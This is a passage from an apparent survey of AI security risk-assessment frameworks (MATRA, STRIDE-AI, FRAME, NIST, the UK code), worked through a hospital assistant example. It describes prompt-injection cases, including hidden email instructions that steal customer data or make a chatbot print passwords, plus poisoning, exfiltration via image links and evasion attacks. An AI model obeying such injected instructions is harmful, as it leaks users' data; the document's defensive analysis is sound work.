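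These objections apply less to Intel's method than to listing assets from scratch. The library links assets to threats, a connection Shostack finds missing. The eight asset types are based on how AI systems work rather than on what the owner values, so a hospital that had never heard of hyperparameters would still have to consider them. However, the method would miss the email keys, because no AI asset depends on them.

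The best defence of starting with assets that Shostack quotes comes from Gunnar Peterson, a reviewer of his book. Peterson thinks that banks and healthcare companies find it easier to begin with accounts and confidential data, and that doing so lets more of the organisation take part and lets the team connect threats to business losses. Shostack agrees about the connection but finds that assets come up naturally once a team has discovered a flaw. He concludes that the right starting point depends on who is doing the work. That seems sensible for the hospital, where the managers know what a leak of patient records would mean and the engineers know which programs can open them.

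Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, offers an alternative for language models. A team diagrams the software and goes through eight prompts: prompt injection, hallucination, treating the model as human, answers nobody can explain, training problems, over-reliance, missing security engineering and bias. The over-reliance prompt would make the hospital consider the nurse with three hundred drafts to approve, whom Intel's eight asset types leave out. Shostack considers PHANTOM-B easier to learn and use than ATLAS, but he reports no trial of either.

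### Two teams at a vehicle maker

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared STRIDE, a method of finding security threats, with an asset-based version of it, though not on an AI system. Two teams of industry experts analysed the same design for a phone app that updates the software in vehicles. One team used STRIDE, which checks each part of a system diagram for six kinds of threat, such as tampering and the disclosure of information. The other used the version that begins with an analysis of assets and pursues only threats to the most important ones. Each team had three hours of training and up to six hours for the work.

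| | STRIDE | Assets first |
|---|---|---|
| Team members | 3 | 4 |
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
| Correct | 12 | 13 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct and high-priority | 4 | 8 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

The assets-first team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more. It also discussed how an attack would work in more detail, contrary to what critics of asset lists would expect. For example, the STRIDE team wrote that "the phone can be hacked" without discussing how.

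Tuma and colleagues acknowledge that, with only two teams, the result may be due more to the people than to the technique. The assets-first team had an extra member, a trainee, and the STRIDE team finished about an hour early. Both teams began by drawing the software, so the study also does not settle the argument with Shostack. It suggests that adding assets to such a drawing helps a team find the threats that matter most, but it does not compare assets with a catalogue of attacks.

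### Relevant attacks are not ranked attacks

Intel's method does not rank risks, although asset-centred threat modelling often involves some ranking, as Shostack (2008) observed in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*. The method separates attacks that could work from those that could not, without assessing how likely they are or how much damage they would do. It orders capabilities by how much control the attacker has, which may not match how much harm the attacker could cause. If a hospital ran a separate chatbot for its HIV clinic, an attacker who could only monitor which patients used it might do more harm than one who could rewrite old test results.

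The method does not rank controls either, but a team could get a rough ranking by deleting one capability at a time from the footprint, as if a control had removed it, and rerunning the comparison to see how many attacks drop out of scope. To account for harm as well, the team would need asset values like those in Breier and colleagues' framework.

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, start from assets but go on to rank the risks and trace the path of each attack. The owner of a system rates how bad it would be to lose the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset. For the worst outcomes, the assessor draws an attack tree, which divides the outcome into objectives that an attacker must achieve and lists the possible routes to each. Every route gets a likelihood of low, moderate or high. An attacker will take the easiest route to each objective but has to achieve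 them all, so:

likelihood of the outcome = the lowest, over all objectives, of the highest likelihood among that objective's routes

The assessor then multiplies this likelihood by the impact. Van hamme and colleagues applied the method to OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands, browse the web and send messages. In their scenario, a software developer uses it to answer customers' emails, and a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to steal other customers' details. The attacker's two objectives are to manipulate the model and to get the data out. Van hamme and colleagues rated both as highly likely and the impact as high, which gave the maximum risk score of 9.

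Running the agent's commands in a sealed environment without network access left the risk score at 9, because the agent could still send the data by email or hide it in the address of an image that the developer's chat program would load automatically. The score fell to 3 only with a list of approved email recipients and a filter for suspicious links. The model remained just as easy to manipulate, but the attacker no longer had a good way to get the data out. An asset list would have identified the customers' details as valuable, but the tree showed why the sealed environment would fail to protect them.

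MATRA also covers accidents, which Intel's method leaves out because its footprint includes only what attackers can do. If the developer asks for a routine correction to one booking and the model doesn't limit the command to that booking, it could overwrite every booking. Van hamme and colleagues scored a scenario of this kind at 6, and at 3 when the agent had read-only access to the database.

MATRA's ratings are still expert opinions, and Van hamme and colleagues demonstrated the method on a single agent. They also warn that the formula may underestimate the risk when several moderately likely routes combine, because it would give a system with one such route the same score as a system with ten. They therefore advise teams to look at the total number of routes as well.

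## Frameworks that rate likelihood and impact: Microsoft, STRIDE-AI and FRAME

Microsoft's AI security risk assessment starts from controls and uses ratings to decide which are urgent. Microsoft surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. It then adapted the controls in the 2013 edition of ISO 27001, ISO's main standard for information security, to each stage of building and running an AI system. Microsoft advises organisations without a working security programme to set one up first, and the rest to repeat the assessment once or twice a year. Dark Reading's *Companies Must Assess Threats to AI & ML Systems in 2022* covered the assessment's release.

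### Controls along the life cycle

One group of controls covers written policies. Seven others cover data collection, data processing, model training, deployment, monitoring, incidents and disaster recovery. Each control comes with a "threat statement", which describes what could happen without it. These are four examples, slightly shortened:

| Stage | What could happen | Control | At the hospital |
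|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data comes from untrusted sources | Keep a list of trusted sources and get approval for others | Approve each batch of old replies |
| Data collection | Someone alters a dataset without permission | Check its cryptographic hash before use | Compare the archive with the approved version |
| Data processing | An attacker changes the processing software | Secure the software | Give everyone who cleans the text a separate account |
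| Model training | A model trained in ideal conditions fails under attack | Choose models under the conditions they will face | Include misspelt and misleading messages in the tests |

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so the hospital could detect tampering with its archive after approval. The hash would not reveal a wrong dose that was already there when the archive was approved. Microsoft also warns teams not to automatically trust data from a running system as training data. That would apply to sent replies if the hospital added them to its archive.

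Microsoft recommends rating the severity of leaving out each control, and suggests five levels from "informational" to "critical". The hospital's assistant would be critical on three counts: it takes in regulated medical data, a bad reply could kill someone, and Microsoft counts health as critical infrastructure. These criteria describe the system, not the control, so every control on the assistant would be rated critical. The levels could help a hospital decide which of its AI systems to examine first, but not which safeguard to buy for this one. They also overlap, since sensitive personal data appears under both "critical" and "high".

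Likelihood has two parts, which are how easily an attacker can reach the model and whether techniques for attacking it are available. Impact is the effect on the organisation. Microsoft offers this table as a starting point:

| Attack | Likelihood | Impact | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | High | Low | High |
| Evasion | High | Medium | High |
| Inference (learning about the training data) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
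| Inversion (reconstructing the training data) | Medium | High | Medium |
| Poisoning | Low | High | Low |

Microsoft does not combine the columns into a score, and tells teams to make their own version of the table with security staff, engineers and people who test AI by attacking it. A team that wants a score should leave out exploitability, because it matches likelihood in every row. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, likelihood times impact gives extraction and poisoning 3 points each. Multiplying by exploitability as well would in effect count likelihood twice, raising extraction to 9 and leaving poisoning at 3.

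### What MITRE ATLAS can and cannot settle

A team needs a catalogue to find out which attack techniques are available. In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Microsoft's announcement, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), describes it as a first attempt to collect known techniques for attacking machine learning. The matrix grew into MITRE ATLAS.

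ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Its material comes from real incidents, demonstrations by security teams and academic research, as Mauri and Damiani explain in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). An entry therefore shows that someone has found a way to carry out an attack, possibly only in a laboratory, but not how often criminals use it. The hospital could use ATLAS to check that a technique exists, but would still have to estimate its likelihood. ATLAS also has no steps for assessing a particular system, so other frameworks tend to use it as one component.

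### Two methods called STRIDE-AI

One of the vehicle maker's teams used STRIDE, a method for finding six kinds of threat. Two pairs of researchers have adapted it for AI, both under the name STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani's version starts from assets. It first appeared in *STRIDE-AI*, a 2021 conference paper that they extended in 2022. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), published in May by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, describes a separate method for generative AI that multiplies likelihood by impact.

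Anyone searching for either method should check the researchers' names. *ASTRIDE* (2025), a paper about AI agents, credits an asset-centred STRIDE-AI to "Zhou et al." and lists Mauri and Damiani's work separately.

The table shows how each pair interprets the six threats.

| STRIDE threat | Property at risk, in Mauri and Damiani | Example for AI, in Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A fake model service collects users' prompts |
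| Tampering | Integrity | An attacker poisons the data or the model |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Missing logs make an output impossible to trace |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An attacker recovers training data by querying the model |
| Denial of service | Availability | Costly inputs exhaust the computers |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A user gets round the model's safety limits |

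Mauri and Damiani use ENISA's six asset categories. For each asset, the owner lists what it is for, and staff called action managers add what it depends on and how it could fail. This is failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers have long used in aerospace and manufacturing. The prompts include "What must the asset not do?" and "What has gone wrong with this asset in the past?" The hospital's nurses could answer both without any security training. An analyst then works out which security properties each failure would violate and which threats could cause it.

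The two researchers define some properties precisely. They call a training set confidential if an observer of the model learns no more about any one entry than if a random entry had replaced it. At the hospital, replacing one patient's letter with a random letter should not change what an outsider can learn about that patient. Taken literally, the definition is too strict for almost any useful model, because each training example can change the weights a little. A workable version would state how much difference is acceptable.

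Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Sensors send readings to a data logger, which signs them, and the energy company adds labels before passing the data on for training. An attacker could poison the training data by inserting false readings or changing the labels. The analysts could rule out false readings because of the signatures, but not false labels, because the company adds labels after the logger signs the readings. A general warning about poisoning would not have shown that the signatures stop only the first attack.

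The example doesn't list confidentiality as a required property for any of its eight data assets. That may be reasonable for solar output, but a hospital that copied the table would miss the obvious risk of exposing patient data.

Mauri and Damiani rank threats with DREAD, a method that rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability on a scale from 1 to 10. They use it as a quick first pass, and acknowledge that its subjective ratings can give inconsistent results and that experts no longer recommend relying on it alone. They leave the choice of controls to later work, so the hospital would need another source for that, such as Microsoft's assessment.

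### Likelihood times impact, from 1 to 25

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Likelihood is 1 for attacks that need large resources and have no public tools, such as poisoning a model's weights, and 5 for attacks that almost anyone can automate, such as typing a malicious prompt. Impact ranges from a slight loss of quality to a leak of personal data or a complete failure of the safety limits.

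| Score | Rating |
|---|---|
| 20–25 | Critical |
| 12–19 | High |
| 6–11 | Medium |
| 1–5 | Low |

They tested the method on a chatbot much like the hospital's assistant. It ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, and read customers' emails to a fictional company. The researchers wrote 50 malicious prompts, ten for each of five kinds of attack, and ran each one three times. About 80% of the attempts succeeded. In one, an email containing hidden instructions got the chatbot to report that it had made the sender an administrator and to print a list of passwords. The researchers rated this kind of attack 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which gave 20, or "critical". (The caption of their scoring chart reserves "critical" for scores above 20, which would have made it only "high".)

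They then stripped formatting codes from incoming documents and marked the text of each email as content, not instructions. The success rate fell to 15%. Some figures for single kinds of attack must be rounded, since 85% of 30 attempts is 25.5, but the improvement is large. The researchers lowered the likelihood to 2 and the score to 10, or "medium".

That reduction looks too generous for an attacker who can keep trying. If each email had an independent 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is:

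1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

Ten emails would therefore give the attacker about the same chance as one email did before the fix. Real attempts are not fully independent. An email that fails once may always fail, but an attacker can also learn from failures and write better emails. The hospital should rate likelihood over a month of attempts rather than for a single message. A limit on messages from each sender would then also lower the score.

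Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and that one chatbot in a test environment is limited evidence. They plan a study with several assessors.

### When a catastrophe scores "low"

Under this scheme, an attack with a likelihood of 1 scores at most 5, so it is always rated "low", however many people it might kill. Suppose the hospital assesses two attacks. In one, someone poisons the model's weights so that it recommends fatal doses. In the other, pranksters get the assistant to write rude replies, which nurses have to delete.

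| | Poisoned weights | Rude replies |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood × impact | 1 × 5 = 5 (low) | 5 × 2 = 10 (medium) |
| Assumed frequency | Once in 100 years | 20 times a year |
| Assumed cost each time | £50 million | £1,000 |
| Average cost per year | £500,000 | £20,000 |

With these figures, the poisoned weights get half the score of the rude replies but cost 25 times as much on average. The ratings only rank likelihoods and impacts. An impact of 5 is worse than an impact of 2, but the scale doesn't measure how much worse. Here it is 50,000 times as bad, not two and a half times.

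The best-known critique of such ratings is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008). Cox examined tables that convert frequency and severity ratings into priority levels, and noted that little research had tested whether they improve decisions. He found that the tables can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

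A simple table can produce the last error. Suppose a likelihood above 50% counts as high, a loss above £50,000 counts as high, and a risk is rated "medium" if one of them is high and "low" if neither is. A 70% chance of losing £5,000 is then medium and a 40% chance of losing £35,000 is low, even though the average loss is £3,500 for the first and £14,000 for the second.

Cox warned that the tables do worst when more frequent events tend to be less severe, and that they can then be less reliable than choosing at random. Microsoft's starting table has roughly this pattern, with extraction likely but mild and poisoning unlikely but severe.

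Rating every rare catastrophe "critical" would not solve the problem, because the lowest level of likelihood might cover everything from a one-in-a-hundred chance each year to one in a billion. For an event that would cost £50 million, the expected loss is £500,000 a year at the first likelihood and 5p at the second, so no single rating suits both. Cox worked out conditions under which a table agrees with a numerical ranking. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains them for project managers.

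The risk-management writer Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that the tables can mislead, especially when their users are inexperienced or biased, but finds them useful for keeping a workshop on track and drawing managers' attention to the biggest risks. In a reply to critics, Talbot argues that many readers mistake Cox's article for a case against all such tables, and that studying a badly defined table without the information people put into it is a poor guide to real use. This is a fair defence of using a table to run a first meeting, but a much weaker one for a hospital that wants to divide a budget by the scores, because good information does not make the levels any narrower.

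*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the ratings with ranges of real quantities and probability distributions. ThreatFinderAI's loss estimates are one attempt at this, and *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attack* (2026) uses similar simulations to help managers compare security investments. Because records of attacks are scarce, a realistic estimate of how often weights are poisoned might range from once in ten years to once in ten thousand years. Even a range that wide is more useful than a rating of 1, because it shows managers how uncertain the estimate is.

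*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) still multiplies likelihood by impact, but passes the result through a curve that gives extra weight to high scores. It then adjusts the score for factors such as regulation, technical exposure and where the system runs. Because the curve only rises, it doesn't change the order of the products. If a rare catastrophe and a near-certain nuisance both start at 5, only the later adjustments could separate them.

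Mauri and Damiani suggest a simpler safeguard. The team rates how bad each failure would be and uses that rating as the minimum for any threat that could cause it. A fatal dose would then stay near the top of the hospital's list, however unlikely the attack seemed. But a hospital can imagine many fatal failures, so it would still need a way to choose among them.

### FRAME: 33 questions and a list of attacks

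*FRAME*, which Avishag Shapira, Simon Shigol and Asaf Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University released in August 2025, removes some of the guesswork from estimating likelihood by using results from published attacks. It is an attack-based method with a fixed list of nearly 80 attacks, many of them variants that differ in what the attacker knows or what feedback the model gives.

A person who knows the system answers 33 questions with one type of attacker in mind, such as an employee or a customer. Eleven questions cover how bad various outcomes would be, 18 cover conditions that make attacks easier or harder, and four cover the model and its use. ChatGPT rewrites the questions to fit the system. For a shop's review-ranking model, "specific inputs" became "specific product reviews". The rewording should help people who know their system but not the research on attacks. Once the questions are answered,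 the rest of the calculation is automatic.

Software turns each answer about outcomes or conditions into a number from 0 to 1. The feasibility of an attack is the product of the numbers for all the conditions it needs:

feasibility = condition 1 × condition 2 × condition 3 × …

If an attack needs four conditions and each scores 0.8, multiplying the scores gives a feasibility of 0.41. With ten such conditions, it is 0.11. Multiplying makes sense when every condition has to hold, but it makes an attack look harder when it is described in more detail. If the designers split one condition into two closely related ones, both scoring 0.8, the feasibility falls by a fifth even though the attack is the same.

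The software excludes some attacks altogether, such as those that need a model's confidence scores when users see only its decisions. This resembles Intel's rule that an attack is out of scope if the attacker lacks the necessary access.

### Success rates from published attacks

For each remaining attack, the software looks up success rates from published experiments on similar systems. If it finds no exact match, it relaxes the criteria step by step and gives closer matches more weight. If attacks succeeded 90% of the time in close matches and 60% in looser ones, and the close matches had twice the weight, the estimate would be 80%.

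FRAME treats digital attacks, such as editing an image file, separately from physical ones, such as putting a sticker on a road sign. The remaining formulas are:

likelihood for each mode = scaled feasibility × success rate

overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)

risk score = 10 × overall likelihood × impact

Suppose the hospital also has a model that sorts patients' photographs of moles into urgent and routine, and a patient wants to jump the queue. The patient could edit the photograph or draw on the mole. Editing has a scaled feasibility of 0.75 and a success rate of 0.8, so its likelihood is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Drawing has a scaled feasibility of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.5, so its likelihood is 0.3. The overall likelihood is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72, and with an impact of 0.8 the attack scores about 5.8 out of 10.

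The success rates are the most original part of the method, but the data behind them is uneven across fields. ChatGPT-4o extracted the records from papers published since 2010 in leading conferences and journals. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%. From 2017 until vision research peaked in 2021, there were ten times as many papers on vision as on language. The estimate for the mole photographs would therefore rest on much more evidence than the one for the hospital's text assistant.

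Only about 4% of the recorded attacks target availability, although such attacks make up roughly a third of FRAME's list. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average. Errors in success rates matter more than errors in paper titles because they directly affect the score. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work, which creates a bias that checking the records can't reveal.

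The list of attacks does not include prompt injection, which Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz consider the easiest attack. The questionnaire accepts a large language model as the system under assessment, so the hospital could complete it and receive a ranking that omits this attack.

### An impact formula that runs backwards

Shapira and colleagues write that the impact score rises with the number of harmful outcomes and their severity. The formula they print does the opposite:

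printed impact = (1 − severity 1) × (1 − severity 2) × …

FRAME links an attack that reconstructs training data to two outcomes, exposing individual examples and revealing general features of the data. If the hospital rates their severity at 0.8 and 0.5, the printed formula gives an impact of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If it then raises the first rating to 0.9, the impact falls to 0.05. Rating either outcome at the maximum severity of 1 would reduce the impact to zero and remove the attack from the ranking.

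The formula probably lacks a "1 −" at the front, which the formula for overall likelihood has:

corrected impact = 1 − (1 − severity 1) × (1 − severity 2) × …

This gives 0.9 for the original ratings and 0.95 after the increase, as the text describes.

The published scores suggest that the software uses the corrected version. The same evasion attack, in which someone adjusts an input by trial and error, scores 7.48 on two of the test systems and 5.984 on the other two. The second score is exactly 0.8 times the first, which fits a single outcome with a severity of 1 on the first pair and 0.8 on the second. The printed formula could produce this ratio only with severities of 0 and 0.2, but the owners of all four systems considered this attack one of their most serious. The error is therefore probably only in the paper, but anyone who builds a spreadsheet from the paper will get a ranking that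 treats the most severe outcomes as the least severe.

### Why the list changes the ranking

FRAME takes the logarithm of each attack's feasibility and rescales it against the other listed attacks before using it in the risk score. The most feasible attack gets 1, the least feasible gets 0, and the rest fall in between. An attack's rank can therefore depend on which other attacks are listed.

Suppose the list has three digital attacks with feasibilities of 0.4, 0.04 and 0.004. Each feasibility is a tenth of the one before, so the scaled values are 1, 0.5 and 0. The designers then add a fourth digital attack, D, with a feasibility of 0.00004. In the table, "Success × impact" is the success rate multiplied by the impact.

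| Attack | Feasibility | Success × impact | Score with three attacks | Score with D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| C | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.00004 | 0.5 | Not listed | 0 |

Adding an attack that almost nobody could carry out moves B above A and raises C from 0 to 2.5, even though the system, the attacker and the defences are the same. A hospital that reran FRAME after an update to the list of attacks could change its priorities for no good reason.

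The scaling also hides general improvements. If the hospital made every attack ten times harder, all the logarithms would fall by the same amount, and the scores would hardly change. The scores are therefore unsuitable for tracking progress or comparing systems, although Shapira and colleagues do compare them across their test systems. Scaling against the same fixed limits for every system would solve both problems.

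### Six systems and three experts

The researchers applied FRAME to six systems in use at organisations. The table shows the highest-ranked attack on each system and the experts' rating of how well the whole ranking reflected real risks.

| System | Attacker | Highest-ranked attack | Score | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of product reviews | Someone posing as a buyer | Evasion by trial and error | 5.984 | 9/10 |
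| Detection of malicious emails | Outside sender | Evasion by trial and error | 7.48 | 9/10 |
| Traffic control in a mobile network | Infected devices | Poisoning with a backdoor | 7.0 | 10/10 |
| Ranking of product images | Seller | Evasion by trial and error | 7.48 | 8/10 |
| Control of satellite beams | Infected devices | Evasion by trial and error | 7.389 | 10/10 |
| Relevance of products to searches | Seller | Evasion by trial and error | 5.984 | 8/10 |

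The experts gave an average rating of 9 out of 10. For the five highest-ranked attacks on each system, their ratings averaged 9.2 for the accuracy of the scores and 8.9 for relevance. Developers and researchers who worked on the systems also agreed with the priorities, though for the product images they endorsed only the first three of the five attacks.

These ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because everyone saw FRAME's answers first, and agreeing with a plausible list is much easier than producing the same list unprompted. The three experts then discussed each system and completed the questionnaire together, so their ratings are not independent. A better test would have had each expert rank the attacks separately, without seeing the scores, and then compared the rankings. The researchers also did not report attacking the six systems to check the predicted success rates.

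The test was also fairly easy to pass. Evasion by trial and error came first on five of the six systems, so a method that used no questions and always ranked this attack first would have matched FRAME's top result on those five. In one clear mismatch, the experts gave an attack that reconstructs training data a relevance of 2 out of 10 for the product search system, although FRAME had put it in the top five. The researchers counted this as agreement because FRAME's score for the attack was only about 1.5.

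They also used the product review system to show how a control would change the ranking. Retraining the model on adversarial examples cut the two evasion scores from 5.984 and 5.593 to about 1.8 and 1.7, and moved them from the top of the list to fourth and fifth place. They calculated the new scores by multiplying each old score by the attack's success rate after retraining, which was 30%. But the old score already included the original success rate. If an attack scores 6.0 with an original success rate of 75%, the new score should be 6.0 × 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 2.4, while their method gives 1.8. A hospital that used this method to decide what to pay for would overestimate the benefit of retraining, and the error would be largest for attacks that seldom succeeded before retraining.

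## Government frameworks: NIST, the UK code of practice and US bank examiners

Public bodies want organisations to know which AI systems, data and suppliers they have, but leave most of the rating to the people in charge of them. They have mostly avoided scores like FRAME's. NIST sets out its approach in a family of frameworks and catalogues, the British government in a code of practice, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, in a guide for its examiners. Very little of this guidance is compulsory for a private hospital or a bank, even where "shall" appears in nearly every paragraph.

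### The four functions

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, for any organisation that wants to use it. The framework groups 72 outcomes under four functions. The Govern function applies to the whole organisation, and the other three mostly apply to particular systems.

| Function | What the organisation does | Where assets come in | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
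| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and tolerance for risk | Keeps an inventory of its AI systems | Register the assistant, and any AI tool a department bought for itself |
| Map | Describes a system, its purpose and the people it could affect | Looks at the risks of each component, including outside software and data | Examine the original model, the search software and the archive of old replies |
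| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | Evaluates security and resilience | Try to get one patient's record into another's draft |
| Manage | Sets priorities, responds to risks and monitors the results | Monitors pre-trained models and documents residual risk | Repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model |

The inventory under Govern lists systems, so a hospital could satisfy it with one line reading "patient message assistant" and never record the archive. Under Map, the team also has to consider components, but it starts from the system's purpose and whom the system could affect. This is closer to ISO's event-based approach than to its asset-based one.

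This breadth helps the hospital in one respect, because the framework already includes patient safety. Security gets much less attention, with only one of the 22 outcomes under Measure dealing specifically with security and resilience. NIST also sets no scale, formula or acceptable level of risk, so two hospitals could both follow the framework conscientiously and pay for quite different safeguards.

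### From the archive to a written requirement

Specific safeguards come from an older NIST publication, SP 800-53, a general catalogue of more than a thousand controls and enhancements. US federal agencies have to use it for their information systems, including those at federally run veterans' hospitals, but private hospitals can use whichever parts they like.

Nobody applies the whole catalogue. An agency first rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings then decides which baseline, or starting set of controls, the agency uses:

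system level = the highest of (confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The low baseline has about 150 controls and enhancements, the moderate one about 290 and the high one about 370. If the archive were a separate system, rated high for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, the hospital would start from the high baseline, which includes strong availability controls that the archive hardly needs. The hospital could remove some of these if it justified doing so. Unlike Breier and colleagues' method, this one rates the three properties separately, but using the highest rating to choose the baseline removes much of the benefit.

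An overlay is a ready-made set of changes to a baseline for a particular kind of technology. It can add controls, drop them, or fill in details the catalogue leaves blank. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five situations: using generative AI such as assistants, using predictive models, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile gives each outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 a priority for each of three kinds of work: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The Cybersecurity Framework has six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover). NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also has a function called Govern, which confuses people. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) uses the six functions to connect technical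 risk with decisions by senior managers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten voluntary practices for incidents caused by AI agents, also based on the Cybersecurity Framework.

The hospital could get from its archive to a requirement like this:

1. It enters the archive in its data inventory, with an owner, a source and a location. The Cybersecurity Framework has an outcome for data inventories under Identify.
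2. It picks the outcome that covers tampering. Under Protect, this is the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data.
3. It finds a matching control in the catalogue. Control SI-7 requires an organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information, and to act when they find one. The organisation specifies which information and what action. ("SI" here is short for system and information integrity, and has nothing to do with AI.)
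4. It fills in those blanks, with an overlay as a guide. It names the archive and the model weights, and decides that a failed check will stop training.
5. It writes the requirement: before each training run, software compares the archive and the starting weights with their approved hashes, and if either differs, training does not start and an engineer gets an alert.
6. An assessor changes one letter in a copy of the archive and tries to start a training run with it.

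The last step gives a clear pass or fail, which a score for "data storage" would not. But if the hospital names only the archive in the fourth step, somebody could replace the weights without breaking the requirement. SI-7 is also a poor fit for the live patient records, which staff change all day. Limits on who can edit a record and a log of every edit would work better for those, and both are in other parts of the catalogue.

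### NIST's drafts

The catalogue is finished and in use, but NIST released the newer AI documents as drafts. It began the overlays with a concept paper in August 2025 and published a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile that December. Neither creates a legal duty for a private hospital. A hospital that wants to cite them in a contract should name the exact version, because NIST can change the priorities and controls between drafts.

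On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment, describing it as the successor to the 2023 framework, version 1.0. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies adopted for AI in autumn 2026. The illustration with the announcement shows the same four functions as version 1.0, so organisations that arranged their work around them may not have to start again.

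Two other NIST drafts from the same autumn deal with the steps before and after choosing controls. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft new edition of its catalogue of attacks and defences, which Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025. The draft concentrates on AI agents and adds an index of attacks on them. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A hospital could use the draft to check whether it had missed a known attack by working from its asset list.

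Witte's draft, from October, covers what happens to a risk after a technical team finds it. Each team records its risks in a register, and the registers feed a profile of the enterprise's most important risks. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists super intelligence among the fields the draft covers. It also recommends describing risks in terms of money, mission and reputation, so that executives can compare them with non-technology risks. A hospital board could then compare the risk of a data leak with that of a faulty roof, if someone could give a credible figure for the data leak.

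A register goes out of date quickly if the hospital fills it in only once, at launch. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The proof supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems, which is a reason for the hospital to budget for monitoring as well as for the initial assessment.

### The UK code and the ETSI standards

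The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The fifth is to identify, track and protect assets, so the code is closer to the asset-based approach than the other government documents discussed here.

The UK code of practice assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators deploy it, and data custodians control the data it uses. The hospital has all three roles because it trained its model further on its own archive. It would still have the developers' duties if it had bought the original model from a supplier.

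The word "shall" marks what an organisation has to do to follow the code, and "should" marks a recommendation. The main provisions under the fifth principle are:

| Provision | Strength | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a full inventory of assets, including how they depend on each other | Shall | Record that drafts depend on the weights, and the weights on the archive |
| Track and authenticate assets and control their versions | Shall | Know which version of the model wrote Tuesday's drafts |
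| Adapt disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI | Shall | Plan for a poisoned archive as well as a flooded server room |
| Be able to restore a known good state | Should | Keep older copies of the archive and the weights |
| Protect sensitive data, such as training data, from unauthorised access | Shall | Limit who can open the archive |
| Check and clean data and inputs, and repeat this when revising the model | Shall | Check new replies before adding them |
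| Protect confidential training data and weights in proportion to the risk | Shall | Guard the weights about as strictly as the archive |

The most valuable words in the table are "how they depend on each other", because an inventory that links the archive to the weights would help the hospital remember to repair both after a poisoning attack.

The provision on restoring a known good state is only a recommendation, but after a poisoning attack it may matter more than any of the others. It is harder to meet than it looks, because the hospital has to keep clean copies for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed, and nobody can be sure how long that is. Suppose the hospital copies its archive every month and keeps each copy for three months. If somebody alters the archive in March and the hospital notices in September, every copy it still has contains the altered text.

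Other principles fill some of the gaps in the fifth. Under the third, developers and operators analyse threats, including poisoning and membership inference. The eighth covers documentation of data, models and prompts, and requires developers who share parts of a model to release cryptographic hashes of those parts. But the code has no scale for likelihood or impact, so the hospital needs another way to rate the risk before it can apply "in proportion to the risk".

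The code is voluntary, even where its provisions say "shall". UK data protection law still requires appropriate security for patient records. A hospital can also make parts of the code binding on a supplier by writing them into the contract. The provision on hashes would be a good place to start because it is easy to meet and check.

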